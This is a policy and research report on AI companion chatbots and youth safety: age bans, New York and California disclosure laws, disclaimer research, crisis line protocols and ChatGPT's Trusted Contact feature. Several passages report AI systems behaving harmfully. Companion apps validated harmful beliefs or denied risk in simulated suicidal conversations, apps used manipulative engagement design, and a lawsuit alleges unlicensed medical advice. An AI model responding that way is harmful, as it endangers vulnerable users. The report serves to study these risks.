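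Some features of the study may exaggerate the reaction. Apart from complete losses of access, it included only disruptions that had provoked documented complaints, so quieter changes are missing. It also measured forums rather than individuals. If upset users post more after a change and contented ones stay away, the share of distressed posts rises even if nobody's mental health has worsened. The software might also mistake some talk of a chatbot's "death" for suicidal expression.

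The researchers also did not measure clinical outcomes or follow users to other services. Most importantly for an age limit, they could not measure the harm it prevented, because forum posts from December 2025 can't show which teenagers would otherwise have become dependent on a character in 2026. Even a real rise in distress after a safety measure therefore doesn't show that the measure was a mistake, since its unknown benefit might outweigh that distress.

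Changing a chatbot's behavior while keeping the service open can cause the same kind of distress. In February 2023 Replika, under regulatory pressure, removed erotic role-play without warning. Users could still talk to their companions, but some felt that the companion was no longer the same, and research that Do and colleagues cite found mourning and worse mental health. Users of ChatGPT also grieved when OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model. Replika's change was narrower than Character.AI's, which ended all open-ended conversation for minors, but both interrupted relationships. A company that chooses behavioral training over a ban may therefore still cause this distress.

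### How teenagers describe companions and limits on them

The grief in the news reports fits how young people used the characters. Blake and colleagues describe three uses in the Discord discussions they studied: calming down when upset, playing with stories and characters, and trying out versions of their own identity. Most of the engaged users had created their own characters. In The Week's *How do teens really use AI companions* (2026), the researchers argue that a ban meant to protect teenagers also ended this creative and expressive play. Tools for making videos and stories may replace some of it, but a teenager who wants to rehearse a hard conversation needs a tool that can reply.

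Other teenagers say they struggle to control their use of AI companions. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analyzes 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had judged likely to come from people aged 13 to 17. The posts describe comfort, recognition and practice for relationships, but also emotional dependence, trouble at school and companions taking the place of friends. Users felt guilt or grief even when they knew the chatbot was artificial. The researchers did not verify anyone's age, and they searched for posts about attachment and overuse, so the posts can't show how common either experience is.

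A teenager who has tried to quit might well welcome a limit, or at least be glad of it a month later. Kieserman and colleagues drew on a small Reddit forum where people discussed being addicted to Character.AI. A ban stops such a teenager from using the chatbot when repeated resolutions have failed, as long as they don't already have another companion app. Namvarpour and colleagues recommend giving users control over the chatbot's memory and their data, along with technical and emotional support for leaving. These measures could help both teenagers who want to stop and those the company forces out.

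### The arithmetic of displacement

Whether a restriction reduces harm depends largely on what replaces the conversations it ends. Suppose that a share *d* of them moves to another AI, a share *p* moves to a person, and a share *g* ends with no help at all, so that *d* + *p* + *g* = 1. Let *k*, *m* and *u* be the rates of harm in those three situations. The harm left per former conversation is then:

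*d*·*k* + *p*·*m* + *g*·*u*

If the company retrains the model instead, the conversations stay where they are. With an original rate of harm *h* and a reduction *r*, the harm left is:

*h*(1 − *r*)

The following rates are invented to compare the two approaches. The original chatbot causes harm in 10 of every 1,000 conversations, and retraining would halve that to 5. The rate is 12 with the AI that users move to, 1 with a person, and 2 with no help. A tenth of the conversations move to a person.

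If 60% of the conversations move to another AI, the restriction leaves 7.2 + 0.1 + 0.6 = 7.9 harmful ones per 1,000, which is worse than retraining. If only 20% move, it leaves 2.4 + 0.1 + 1.4 = 3.9, which is better. The two policies break even when 31% move. With *p* held fixed, the general break-even share is:

*d* = [*h*(1 − *r*) − *p*·*m* − (1 − *p*)·*u*] / (*k* − *u*)

The answer is sensitive to the other rates as well. Each row below the first changes one assumption and keeps the rest.

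| Assumption | Retraining leaves | Restriction leaves if 60% move | Restriction leaves if 20% move | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 5 | 7.9 | 3.9 | 31% |
| Retraining removes only a fifth of the harm | 8 | 7.9 | 3.9 | 61% |
| The other AI is safer (*k* = 6) | 5 | 4.3 | 2.7 | 78% |
| Going without help is riskier (*u* = 8) | 5 | 9.7 | 8.1 | None |

In the last row, retraining does better even if nobody moves to another AI, because most people who lose the chatbot go without help and often come to harm. This might be true of a suicidal teenager with nobody to call. Losing the chatbot would probably help more than harm a teenager who gives up a few hours of role-play a week and sleeps more.

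The public evidence does not establish any of these numbers for Character.AI. The company's reason for the ban amounts to a claim that *r* is low for reliance, since better filters would not stop teenagers from becoming attached. On *k*, ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports that a watchdog group found that some of the product's safeguards failed and judged it an "unacceptable risk" to children. That shows problems with one likely destination, but not whether it is better or worse than Character.AI was. A minor who gets past the age check also belongs in *d*, with the adult version of the same site as the "other AI". The rate of harm there could be higher than *h*.

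Averages can also mislead if the most dependent teenagers are the most determined to find a replacement, because the conversations that move will be riskier than the ones that stop. Most of the harm could then remain even if *d* fell to 20%. The formula also weights all harms equally, from a regretted text message to a suicide attempt, so it would be better to run it separately for each kind.

The formula favors restriction by leaving out lost benefits, such as conversations that calmed someone down or were fun. It also leaves out the temporary distress that Do and colleagues studied, unless that is added to the rates. But the formula covers only former conversations, which works against restriction. An age limit also keeps out children who have not yet started, and they have no lost companion to replace.

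## Disclaimers and the New York and California companion chatbot laws

An age limit like Character.AI's takes companions away from users under that age. New York and California leave companions available to adults and instead require companies to tell some or all users that they are talking to a machine, and to refer suicidal users to crisis services. A notice costs companies almost nothing to display and gives few people a reason to switch to another app, but it protects users only if reading it changes what they do.

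### What the two states require

New York's law, Article 47 of the General Business Law, took effect on November 5, 2025. *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (AGORA, 2025) defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted emotional questions, and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. The law exempts customer service bots, internal business tools, and systems designed and marketed primarily for research, technical help or efficiency.

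The company must clearly and conspicuously notify every user that they are not communicating with a human. Notice is required at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours while the interaction continues. A New Yorker who talks with a companion from 8 p.m. until 1 a.m. should see the notice at 8 and again by 11, while someone who talks for two and a half hours every evening sees it once a day. The law doesn't define a continuing interaction, so it is unclear whether a ten-minute break restarts the three-hour period.

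California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, defines companion chatbots more broadly than New York's law but requires notices in fewer cases. It covers any system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across conversations. *Adam's Law*, by the lawyers Eichen and Leong (2026), concludes that this probably includes some general-purpose chatbots. But an adult must receive a notice only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human (LegiScan, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025). The law requires reminders every three hours, which also suggest a break, only for users the company knows are minors. An early draft on LegiPlex, a site that compares versions of bills, would have required notices for everyone at the start of each interaction and every three hours.

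Both laws also require a crisis protocol. In New York, companies must make reasonable efforts to detect users' suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and must refer those users to a crisis service. California's protocol must prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must include a similar referral. California also requires companies to publish the protocol's details.

Neither law would help the woman asking whether to leave her boyfriend much. She knows that ChatGPT isn't a person, so California requires no notice. OpenAI could argue that New York's law doesn't cover ChatGPT because the company did not design it to simulate a relationship. Even if the law does apply, she would see a one-line notice that she isn't talking to a human, but no warning that the chatbot's advice is based only on her side of the story.

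California has already rewritten its rules for minors. Governor Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on September 10, 2026. It deletes the duties that SB 243 imposes when a company knows a user is a minor. The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the replacement duties don't start until July 1. Based on the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), this seems to leave six months in which California requires no three-hour reminder for anyone.

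| | New York, Article 47 | California, SB 243 | California, Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | November 2025 | January 2026 | Mostly from July 2027 |
| Notice that the chatbot is an AI | All users | Known minors, and anyone whom the chatbot could reasonably mislead | Children |
| Repetition | Every three hours | Every three hours for known minors, with a suggested break | Periodically in long conversations |
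| Crisis protocol | Detection and referral | Prevention of harmful content, and referral | Also an alert to a parent or direct access to a crisis line if the threat is imminent |
| Reporting | None | Annual reports from July 2027 | Risk assessments, and audits from 2029 |
| Who can act | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day | Injured users, for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Prosecutors, up to $15,000 per child for each intentional violation, and harmed children or their parents |

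Adam's Law relies much less on notices than SB 243 does. By default, a child's session must end after one hour, and daily use after two, so a child would not reach a reminder set for the third hour. The law also regulates what the chatbot says, which a notice doesn't change. Companies must take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from flattering a child excessively, claiming to have emotions, or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support.

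### Compliance and enforcement so far

A missing notice is easier to detect than unlicensed therapy. An investigator can check for the notice by keeping a conversation going for three hours and taking screenshots. The crisis protocol is harder to check because a chatbot may respond to "I want to die" but miss a less direct statement. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) also finds it unclear how effective California's safeguards must be to comply with the law.

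The protocols may not work well. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) simulated 20-turn conversations with suicidal users and counted harmful behaviors, such as validating harmful beliefs or denying that the user was at risk. Companion apps averaged 15.1 instances per conversation, compared with 5.0 for general-purpose chatbots. But the simulated users were Singaporean, so the study doesn't test compliance with either state's law.

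New York's enforcement has so far consisted mostly of announcements. WSHU's *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots* (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul sent AI companies an open letter when the law took effect. *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026) reports that Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit for AI safety, digital scams and privacy a year later. No lawsuit under Article 47 appears to have been made public by early December 2026. Companies may be complying, or the attorney general may have settled matters privately or had other priorities.

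The maximum penalty of $15,000 a day is modest for a large company. A year without notices would cost about $5.5 million if a court counted one violation per day. The attorney general can also ask a court to order the company to stop, which could matter more than the fine for a companion app.

California's first law leaves enforcement largely to users. They must show that a violation injured them, which would be hard to prove if the violation was a missing reminder. A suit over sexual content may have a better chance. Focal News' *Bay Area Mother Sues Google and PolyBuzz Developer* (2026) reported in December that Nadeze Connelly had invoked California's new chatbot law after her nine-year-old daughter gained access to sexually explicit role-play. The complaint alleges that the app, PolyBuzz, had no age verification.

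That allegation could also weaken a claim under SB 243, because the duties toward minors apply only when the company knows that a user is a minor, and a company that never checks ages knows this about few of its underage users. SB 243's rule on sexual content is also narrow. It covers images and direct statements that the minor should engage in sexual conduct, so some written role-play might fall outside it. Starting in July 2027, Adam's Law will require companies either to determine users' ages or to give everyone the protections meant for children.

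States have mostly sued chatbot companies under older, broader laws. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) described Kentucky's case against Character.AI as the first state action against an AI chatbot. Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reported that eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults. Such laws let a state challenge how a company designs and describes its product, not only whether it gave the required notice.

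New York has also moved toward rules on how chatbots behave. A law Hochul signed on October 28, 2026 bans a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" in conversations with minors. Levy says it takes effect on January 1, while the report on the attorney general's new unit gives June 2027 as the start date for additional child chatbot protections.

California's annual reports should eventually provide some data, because each company will have to state how many crisis referrals its chatbots issued in the previous year. That number will be hard to interpret by itself. A high count could mean that the company detects distress well, that many of its users are in distress, or that the system mistakes song lyrics for distress. The reports won't include how many people in danger received no referral, or how many of those referred contacted the crisis service.

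### How a warning works, and where a repeated notice fails

According to research on product warnings, a warning works only if a person notices it, understands it, believes it is relevant to the decision at hand, and then acts on it.

In a made-up example, 80% of users notice a disclaimer, 95% of those understand it, 30% of those consider it relevant, and 40% of those act on it. About 9% of all users then change what they do. If bold type made everyone notice the disclaimer, that figure would rise to 11%. If better wording doubled the share who found it relevant, it would rise to 18%. Bold type is the easier change, but it helps less in this example because most users already notice the disclaimer.

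People who see the same message under every answer learn that it carries no information about the particular answer, so they stop reading it. This habituation should be slower with a notice every three hours than with one under every reply, though a heavy user would still see the same words hundreds of times a year.

New York's required notice that an AI companion isn't human is easy to understand but of doubtful relevance, since a person who chose the companion, named it and designed its face already knows this. The notice also gives the user nothing to do, whereas SB 243's reminder for minors includes a suggestion to take a break. A more useful notice might give someone asking about medicine the one fact to confirm with a pharmacist, or prompt someone describing a quarrel to consider what the other person would say.

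Specific notices of this kind are harder to mandate because the company's system has to work out what the conversation is about and what could be wrong with the answer. The notice is then part of the advice, and behavioral training could produce it more naturally than a fixed banner could.

Stronger wording may also lead to a constitutional challenge. Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law* reports that the trade group NetChoice is trying to block a California law that requires mental health warnings on social media. NetChoice argues that the state cannot force companies to "act as a mouthpiece" for the government. A plain statement that a chatbot is not human is probably easier to defend than a disputed claim about its effects on mental health.

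### Experiments on disclaimers and reliance

Some of the better evidence comes from the randomized experiment by Cheng and colleagues, in which an AI label lowered people's trust in a reply but not its influence on them. The experiment comes close to testing the notice in New York's law, but participants saw the label only once and were judging an imagined dilemma. It suggests that lower trust in an adviser isn't evidence that a disclaimer has protected people. Most participants in the UK trial followed the chatbot's advice despite a warning, but the warning's effect is unknown because everyone received it.

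*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) tested whether the position of a disclaimer matters. Fifty-two people read short paragraphs about finance, medicine or AI, each with no disclaimer, a small one at the end, a bold one at the end, or a banner at the top. They rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted each paragraph and how much the disclaimer had influenced them. Across 378 ratings, average influence was 3.23 for the small disclaimer, 3.40 for the bold one and 3.26 for the banner, and position had no statistically significant effect.

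That result is very weak evidence, because people who had seen no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12, so the question mostly measured something other than the disclaimer. The sample was also small and highly educated, and nobody had to make a decision based on the paragraphs. Todkar interprets the ratings for the AI paragraphs as a sign that people overlook banners, but for those paragraphs the banner scored only 0.01 lower than no disclaimer.

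One participant in the study said the disclaimer increased their confidence in the AI because it made the AI seem aware of its limitations. If many people react this way, a general statement that the AI can be wrong could make bad advice more persuasive. The ratings do not show how common this reaction is, so it is worth testing.

A good experiment would randomly assign people to see no notice, a standard notice or a specific one, include some answers with known errors, and record whether people checked or followed each answer. It would also need to measure how people react to good advice, because the UK trial had about 1,100 other messages for each potentially harmful one. A disclaimer that made people ignore a tenth of all answers would prevent some harm, but most of the advice they ignored would have been harmless. A useful warning has to make people more careful with bad answers in particular,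 and an identical notice on every answer doesn't help them identify those.

### Could reminders make lonely users feel worse?

Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, argue that mandatory reminders that users are talking to a chatbot may be useless or even harmful. Their February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* draws on other research and does not test reminders itself. The University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee summarizes the paper in *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*.

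They first argue that people in relationships with chatbots already know the chatbot isn't human and become attached anyway. They also argue that this knowledge can encourage attachment. People may confide in a chatbot because they believe it won't judge or gossip about them, and confiding tends to make people feel closer. A reminder might therefore reassure users that it is safe to disclose more.

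The researchers' most serious concern is that reminders could distress users. Some users draw comfort from a companion chatbot but are sad that it isn't a person, and a reminder could bring back that sadness when they feel most alone. In extreme cases, the researchers warn, this could contribute to suicidal thoughts. They cite a young person who expressed a wish to join the chatbot in a final message before dying by suicide. The case shows that a vulnerable user can have this wish, but it isn't evidence that a reminder caused it.

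The argument that users already know what the reminders tell them is convincing, and it fits the experiment by Cheng and colleagues. It is also in some tension with the other points, since a message that tells people nothing new should do little to hurt them or make them confide. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo could reply that timing matters, because hearing a painful fact at a bad moment can hurt someone who already knows it. That is plausible, but how often it happens is an empirical question. In an interview with Higley (2026) in *Ask the expert*, Campos-Castillo called for research on the wording and timing of reminders.

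The wording of the notice could make a considerable difference. New York's enacted text requires only a statement that the user isn't communicating with a human, so a company can phrase the notice gently or add an invitation to contact a friend. Campos-Castillo told Higley that the notice must also tell users that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion," but the enacted text doesn't include that requirement. Companies have less freedom over timing. Laestadius suggests pausing reminders when they might do harm, but New York's three-hour rule has no exception for a user in distress.

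The case for reminders is that companion apps are designed to make users forget what they are talking to. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined five popular apps and found that all of them used highly human-like design, as well as manipulative design to keep people engaged and spending. Replika's character has an animated body, a room and a diary, which suggest that it carries on living while the app is closed. On Linky, users receive unprompted messages from strangers who may be people or AI characters. A single notice at sign-up would have to counteract these features for months.

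Users of an app like Linky can learn something they didn't know from a notice. The same may be true of young children, or of someone who has begun to believe that a character is conscious. A reminder also interrupts the conversation, which might help a person who meant to stop an hour ago, regardless of the reminder's wording. Rauh and colleagues studied the apps' design rather than users' reactions, though, so their findings show why a reminder might be needed but not whether it works.

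For most adults who knowingly chose a companion chatbot, a reminder every three hours probably does little good or harm. Isolated users could be an exception, and an average effect near zero could hide the effect on them. A company could test this by randomly varying the wording and timing of reminders, then tracking users' mood, time in the app and contact with other people. New York requires reminders for adults and California generally doesn't, so comparing adult users in the two states could serve as a rougher test. That comparison would fail if companies showed the same notices nationwide for convenience.

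### What a disclaimer does for the company

A disclaimer can protect a company even if it has no effect on users. In New York, a company avoids a penalty by displaying the required notice. The notice is also evidence against a claim that the company deceived people into thinking they were talking to a person, and it may help the company argue that a user knew the advice could be wrong. A notice that an app isn't medical care supports the maker's account of the app's intended use, although the FDA can still infer a medical purpose from the design.

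This protection has limits. SB 243 and Adam's Law both state that their duties add to those under other laws, so a company that complies can still be sued over the conversation itself. Telling users that the adviser is a machine also doesn't answer a claim that the machine gave dangerous instructions or that the company designed it to keep lonely people talking. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* reports one such suit, which alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health.

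It is hard to predict how much a disclaimer would help in such a case. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* says it is uncertain how tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence, applies to AI companions. A court might give weight to a clear warning about a specific danger but very little to a general disclaimer shown under every message. Crisis protocols could also create evidence against a company. If its records show that it sent a user ten referrals in a week and changed nothing else, a plaintiff could argue that it knew about the danger.

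A company gets most of the legal benefit of a notice by displaying it, but the notice helps users only if they see it, believe it and act on it. The company therefore has little legal incentive to find out whether its notice works, and a study showing that it doesn't could count against it in court. Adam's Law partly addresses this by requiring companies that admit children to test whether samples of children and parents can find and use the safety features. Companies must do this by January 2028 and every two years after that. The tests could reveal that nobody sees a notice, but the law doesn't require companies to measure whether children who see it take a break or talk to someone else.

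## Referral to human help: crisis line protocols and chatbots

New York and California require companion chatbots to have crisis protocols that refer users to human help, often just by showing a phone number. The referral's value depends on whether the user calls and what the person who answers can do. Crisis lines publish rules for their staff, and some could also guide a chatbot in the minutes before a user calls.

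### How a 988 counselor handles a conversation

The 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline is a US network of more than 200 local centers that people can reach by phone, text or online chat. Each center writes its own policy, which must be consistent with the Lifeline's *Suicide Safety Policy* (2024). Counselors must ask everyone about suicide, whatever their reason for getting in touch.

The network's supplemental guide, *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*, requires counselors to ask whether the person has thought about suicide in the past few days and whether they have done anything to harm themselves that day. Counselors may use their own words but should ask within about five minutes, or five to seven messages in a text conversation. Someone who has already taken pills may need an ambulance before any further talk.

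If the person has had suicidal thoughts, the counselor assesses their desire to die, their intent, their capability of acting on it, and any "buffers," such as people who support them. The two then work out a safety plan, ideally in writing, that covers warning signs, ways to cope, distractions, people and professionals to contact, and how to make the person's surroundings safer. The counselor ends by offering follow-up if the person needs it.

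When a counselor believes that a person is likely to seriously harm or kill themselves very soon unless someone acts, the counselor must look for the least invasive step that would keep the person safe. If a man says he has a gun and plans to use it tonight, the counselor might persuade him to give it to his brother during the call. Sending a mobile crisis team of mental health workers to him would be more invasive. If he refuses every alternative, or an attempt is already under way, the counselor must request emergency services, even without his consent.

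A supervisor has to be available at all hours for these decisions. Afterward, a supervisor reviews every request for emergency services, ideally within 72 hours, and considers whether a gentler approach would have worked.

Some critics oppose intervention without the caller's consent, even as a last resort. Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024) argues that 988 has made such intervention systematic, and calls for an end to it. People who fear a visit from the police may avoid calling, or call and hide how much danger they are in. A chatbot that refers them to 988 without explaining when counselors send emergency services leaves out something they may want to know before calling.

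### Samaritans on advice and self-determination

Samaritans, the main crisis charity in the UK and Ireland, connects callers with volunteers at more than 200 branches. Its rule on advice is much stricter than anything in the 988 policy. *Contact a Samaritan* tells callers, "Our advice or opinions are not important," and warns that the phone line may not suit people looking for advice. Volunteers ask questions that help callers explore their feelings, and can provide contact details for specialist organizations. Samaritans explains in *Our mission, vision and values* that telling people what to do takes responsibility away from them.

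The two services also differ on whether a caller may refuse rescue. Mishara and Weisstub wrote in *Resolving Ethical Dilemmas in Suicide Prevention* that Samaritans respected a caller's right to decide to die by suicide, while US helplines had to intervene during an attempt even against the caller's will.

That contrast is probably less sharp now. Samaritans has since revised its policy on self-determination, and its volunteers may call an ambulance for someone who seems unable to make rational decisions, or alert other services when a child or vulnerable adult is at risk of harm. In one year, volunteers raised 3,790 safeguarding concerns, and the charity made 1,198 referrals to outside services such as the ambulance service or the police. The two services now differ mostly in how they treat an adult who seems capable of deciding. A 988 counselor must act if that person has begun an attempt,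 while Samaritans' published rules give volunteers more discretion to respect the decision.

Samaritans volunteers do not see the caller's number, so the organisation can send help only if the caller has given enough information to be identified.

### Callers feel better, but few studies have a control group

Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, reviewed 24 studies of services that suicidal adults can use without a referral or a long wait. Nine covered telephone lines, and the review found that suicidal distress consistently fell after calls. Text services run by counselors had similar results. In a survey of 13,130 people who used the US Lifeline's online chat, two-thirds of the suicidal users found it helpful, and 45% felt less suicidal by the end.

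Follow-up seems to matter to callers as well. Of 550 people whom Lifeline counselors called back after a crisis call, 79.6% believed the follow-up had stopped them from killing themselves. A chatbot could easily check on a user the next day, but a message from software may not mean as much.

The review also includes a Canadian study of 1,206 calls, which found no significant difference in outcomes between volunteers and paid staff. But callers were less depressed and more hopeful at the end of calls with counselors who had taken a suicide intervention course called ASIST. Training may therefore matter more than professional status. This is somewhat reassuring for a service like Samaritans, whose volunteers are not trained mental health professionals, according to *Talk to us on the phone*.

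Most of the evidence compares callers before and after a conversation. This can mislead, because people tend to call when they feel worst, and many would have felt somewhat better an hour later without help. For example, one of the randomized trials in the review tested a website for men with depression or suicidal thoughts. Suicidal thoughts fell among the men sent to the website, but they also fell in the control group, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

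This problem is hard to fix because researchers cannot ethically leave a random half of crisis calls unanswered. Surveys after a call also miss people who hung up in anger, and most studies provide little information about the following weeks. Interested parties also fund some of the research. Madelyn Gould, who led several of the US studies, disclosed in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline* (2025) that the federal agency overseeing 988 paid for the work through Vibrant Emotional Health, the nonprofit that runs the network.

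A study published in *JAMA* in April 2026 used death records from 1999 to 2022 to project how many young people would have died by suicide if 988 had not launched in July 2022. AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026) reports that there had been 35,529 deaths by the end of 2024, 11% fewer than the 39,901 projected. AJMC gives the age range as 15 to 34, but Shastri (2026), in *988 hotline linked to thousands fewer youth suicide deaths since launch*, gives it as 15 to 23.

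Comparisons between states suggest that 988 helped reduce deaths but wasn't the only cause. Deaths were 18.2% below the projection in the states where answered calls rose most, and 10.6% below it in states with low uptake. The 7.6-point gap is probably a better guide to the effect of additional calls than the national 11%. Other services could still account for part of that gap, since states that promoted 988 may also have spent more on mobile crisis teams. Shastri reports that the researchers saw no similar change in England, which had no comparable lifeline. However, Samaritans operates there, so England is better understood as a country that didn't add a new national line.

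### Do people act on a referral?

Figures from 113 Suicide Prevention, a Dutch helpline, come close to the situation of a chatbot user because they cover people who tell software about suicidal thoughts. About 3,800 people a month complete an anonymous test for suicidal thoughts on the helpline's website. Around 70% score in the severe range, but fewer than 10% of those go on to the page about contacting the helpline, according to *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024).

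One possible remedy is to ask people why they don't want to call and respond to their reasons. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019) tested this on Koko, a mental health app, in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention*. A system combining software with human judgment identified users in crisis from their posts. The treatment group received a brief automated message designed to increase their use of the crisis services listed in the app, and the researchers followed up several hours later to see whether participants had used them. The trial enrolled 39,450 people, according to Veeva's *Brief online help seeking barrier reduction intervention*.

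Van der Burgt and colleagues adapted the idea for the Dutch test. They randomized 1,222 people with severe suicidal thoughts and little intention of contacting the helpline. Everyone chose a reason for their reluctance, most often that their problems weren't serious enough. The control group then read the usual general advice. The other group read a reply to the reason they had chosen, with quotations from counselors and from someone who had sought help. At the end, each person could press an "exit" or a "helpline" button.

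The tailored message did not lead more people to the helpline. Among those who finished, 33.1% of the message group pressed the helpline button, compared with 35.7% of the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The message group rated themselves slightly more likely to call later, but the helpline is anonymous, so nobody could check whether they called. More than a third of the participants closed the page before the end. If they are counted as not pressing the button, the shares fall to 20% and 24%.

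Even these lower shares are at least twice the usual rate, although the trial had excluded the people most inclined to call. A direct button at the right moment may be more effective than a persuasive paragraph. The comparison isn't a fair test, because participants had volunteered for a study and both groups had answered a question about their reluctance. Pressing the button also doesn't mean that someone talked to a counselor.

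Referrals by human counselors often go unused as well. In a study of 376 Lifeline callers described by Spahn and colleagues, 44% of those referred to mental health care went on to use it. Callers with health insurance were more likely to do so, and cost was among the main obstacles.

### Ending the conversation or continuing it

The simplest design for a chatbot is to display a crisis number and end the conversation. This appeals to cautious companies because the chatbot can't say anything harmful once the conversation ends. But if most users behave like the people who took the Dutch test, they won't call, and the chatbot will have left them alone at a bad moment. Some will also learn not to mention suicide next time. Ending the conversation also conflicts with the 988 policy, under which counselors should engage most actively with the people at greatest risk.

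In a second design, the chatbot displays the crisis line number and keeps talking. ChatGPT broadly works this way. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training the model to calm the situation, withhold dangerous details and guide the user toward support. A chatbot that keeps talking can ask whether the user has already done something to harm themselves, find out why they don't want to call, and help them decide what to say when the counselor answers.

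A chatbot that gives a crisis line number and continues the conversation is only as safe as its replies. The number would not make up for harmful replies like those Liao and colleagues recorded from companion apps. People might also put off calling if the chatbot is fluent and sympathetic. This design therefore requires training the model's behavior as well as providing a referral.

Both designs depend on recognizing the danger. 988 counselors ask every caller about suicide, while a chatbot usually responds only to signs of risk. Those signs may be spread out, as when a user mentions losing a job in one conversation and asks about the height of a bridge in another a few days later. OpenAI has ChatGPT keep short, temporary notes on serious safety concerns so that it can connect such messages. In the company's tests, these changes increased safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases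 that spanned several conversations. The announcement doesn't give the starting rate, which could have risen from 30% to 42% or from 70% to 97%.

The referral must also suit the user's location. Someone in the US can dial 988, but someone in London needs a British number, such as 116 123 for Samaritans. A chatbot may not know where the user is, and a message in English gives little indication of the country. Crisis lines have had a similar problem. Until September 2024, the US network routed calls by the phone's area code, so a person who had moved from Ohio to Oregon could reach a counselor who knew nothing about services in Oregon. The network still routes text messages by area code and plans to change this by April 2027.

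Crisis services also close. In July 2025, the government ended the 988 option for young LGBTQ+ people. The option had received 69,571 contacts in June, its last full month. A model trained on older text could still recommend it. Companies would do better to take crisis line numbers from an up-to-date list than to rely on the model's training data.

The *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework* (2026) scores an app's crisis support in seven areas, one of which is location and language. It scores this separately from whether the app lists a hotline. In a similar check for chatbots, testers would describe the same crisis from several countries and in several languages, with and without saying where they are. They should also dial the numbers the chatbot gives, since a plausible-looking number may not connect to anyone.

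### Trusted Contact, which brings in a person the user knows

In 2026 OpenAI added Trusted Contact, a feature that can alert someone the user has chosen. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* describes it as optional. The user nominates a person, who has to accept within a week, and either can end the arrangement later.

If software detects a possible serious risk of suicide, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify their trusted contact and encourages the user to reach out to that person directly. A small team of trained reviewers then assesses the case. Digital Watch's *OpenAI introduces a trusted contact safety feature in ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI aims to complete each review in under an hour. If the reviewers agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a brief notice encouraging them to check in. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* describes the contact as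 one part of a wider support network.

| | 988 | Samaritans | ChatGPT with a trusted contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges the danger | A counselor, with a supervisor available | A volunteer, with a safeguarding team | Software, then a trained reviewer |
| Who may step in | A mobile crisis team or emergency services | Ambulance, police or social services | The person the user chose |
| Consent | Counselor seeks it during the call and overrides a refusal only as a last resort | Volunteer can act without it in listed cases, such as a caller who cannot decide | User gives it in advance |

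Consent in advance avoids some of the conflict over 988's interventions. As with a psychiatric advance directive, in which a person with a mental illness records what treatment they would want in a later crisis, the user decides while calm. They can also choose a contact they would want at the door. However, a controlling partner could pressure a user into naming them as the contact. A user in danger can also remove the contact, which respects their choice but defeats the purpose of the feature.

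Human review should prevent many false alarms, such as a notice about a novelist writing a death scene. A mistaken notice would still frighten the contact and embarrass the user, who might then switch the feature off or stop confiding in ChatGPT. OpenAI does not appear to have published how many notices it has sent, how many were mistaken, or what the contacts did next. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers are too quick or too slow to send notices.

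The privacy protections also make the notice less useful. It gives only the general reason, that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way, and includes none of the conversation, so the contact can't tell whether the user plans to act that night or made a bleak remark about the future. The user still loses some privacy, because OpenAI's reviewers have to assess the situation before they send anything.

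Trusted Contact is least useful to people in the most immediate danger and to people with nobody to nominate. An hour is too long for someone who has already taken an overdose, and OpenAI says the feature is not an emergency service. It may also be a poor fit for people who turned to a chatbot to avoid worrying anyone. Samaritans points out that a stranger can be easier to talk to than a friend because the caller doesn't have to worry about the stranger's feelings.

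### When the problem isn't a crisis

Most requests for personal advice have nothing to do with suicide, and not all of the crisis lines' methods apply to them. The woman wondering whether to leave her boyfriend could call Samaritans, which lists relationship and family problems among the common reasons people get in touch. A volunteer would help her talk about the missed dinner and the two earlier occasions, but would not say whether to leave him. Under OpenAI's policy, ChatGPT should handle questions about breakups in a similar way.

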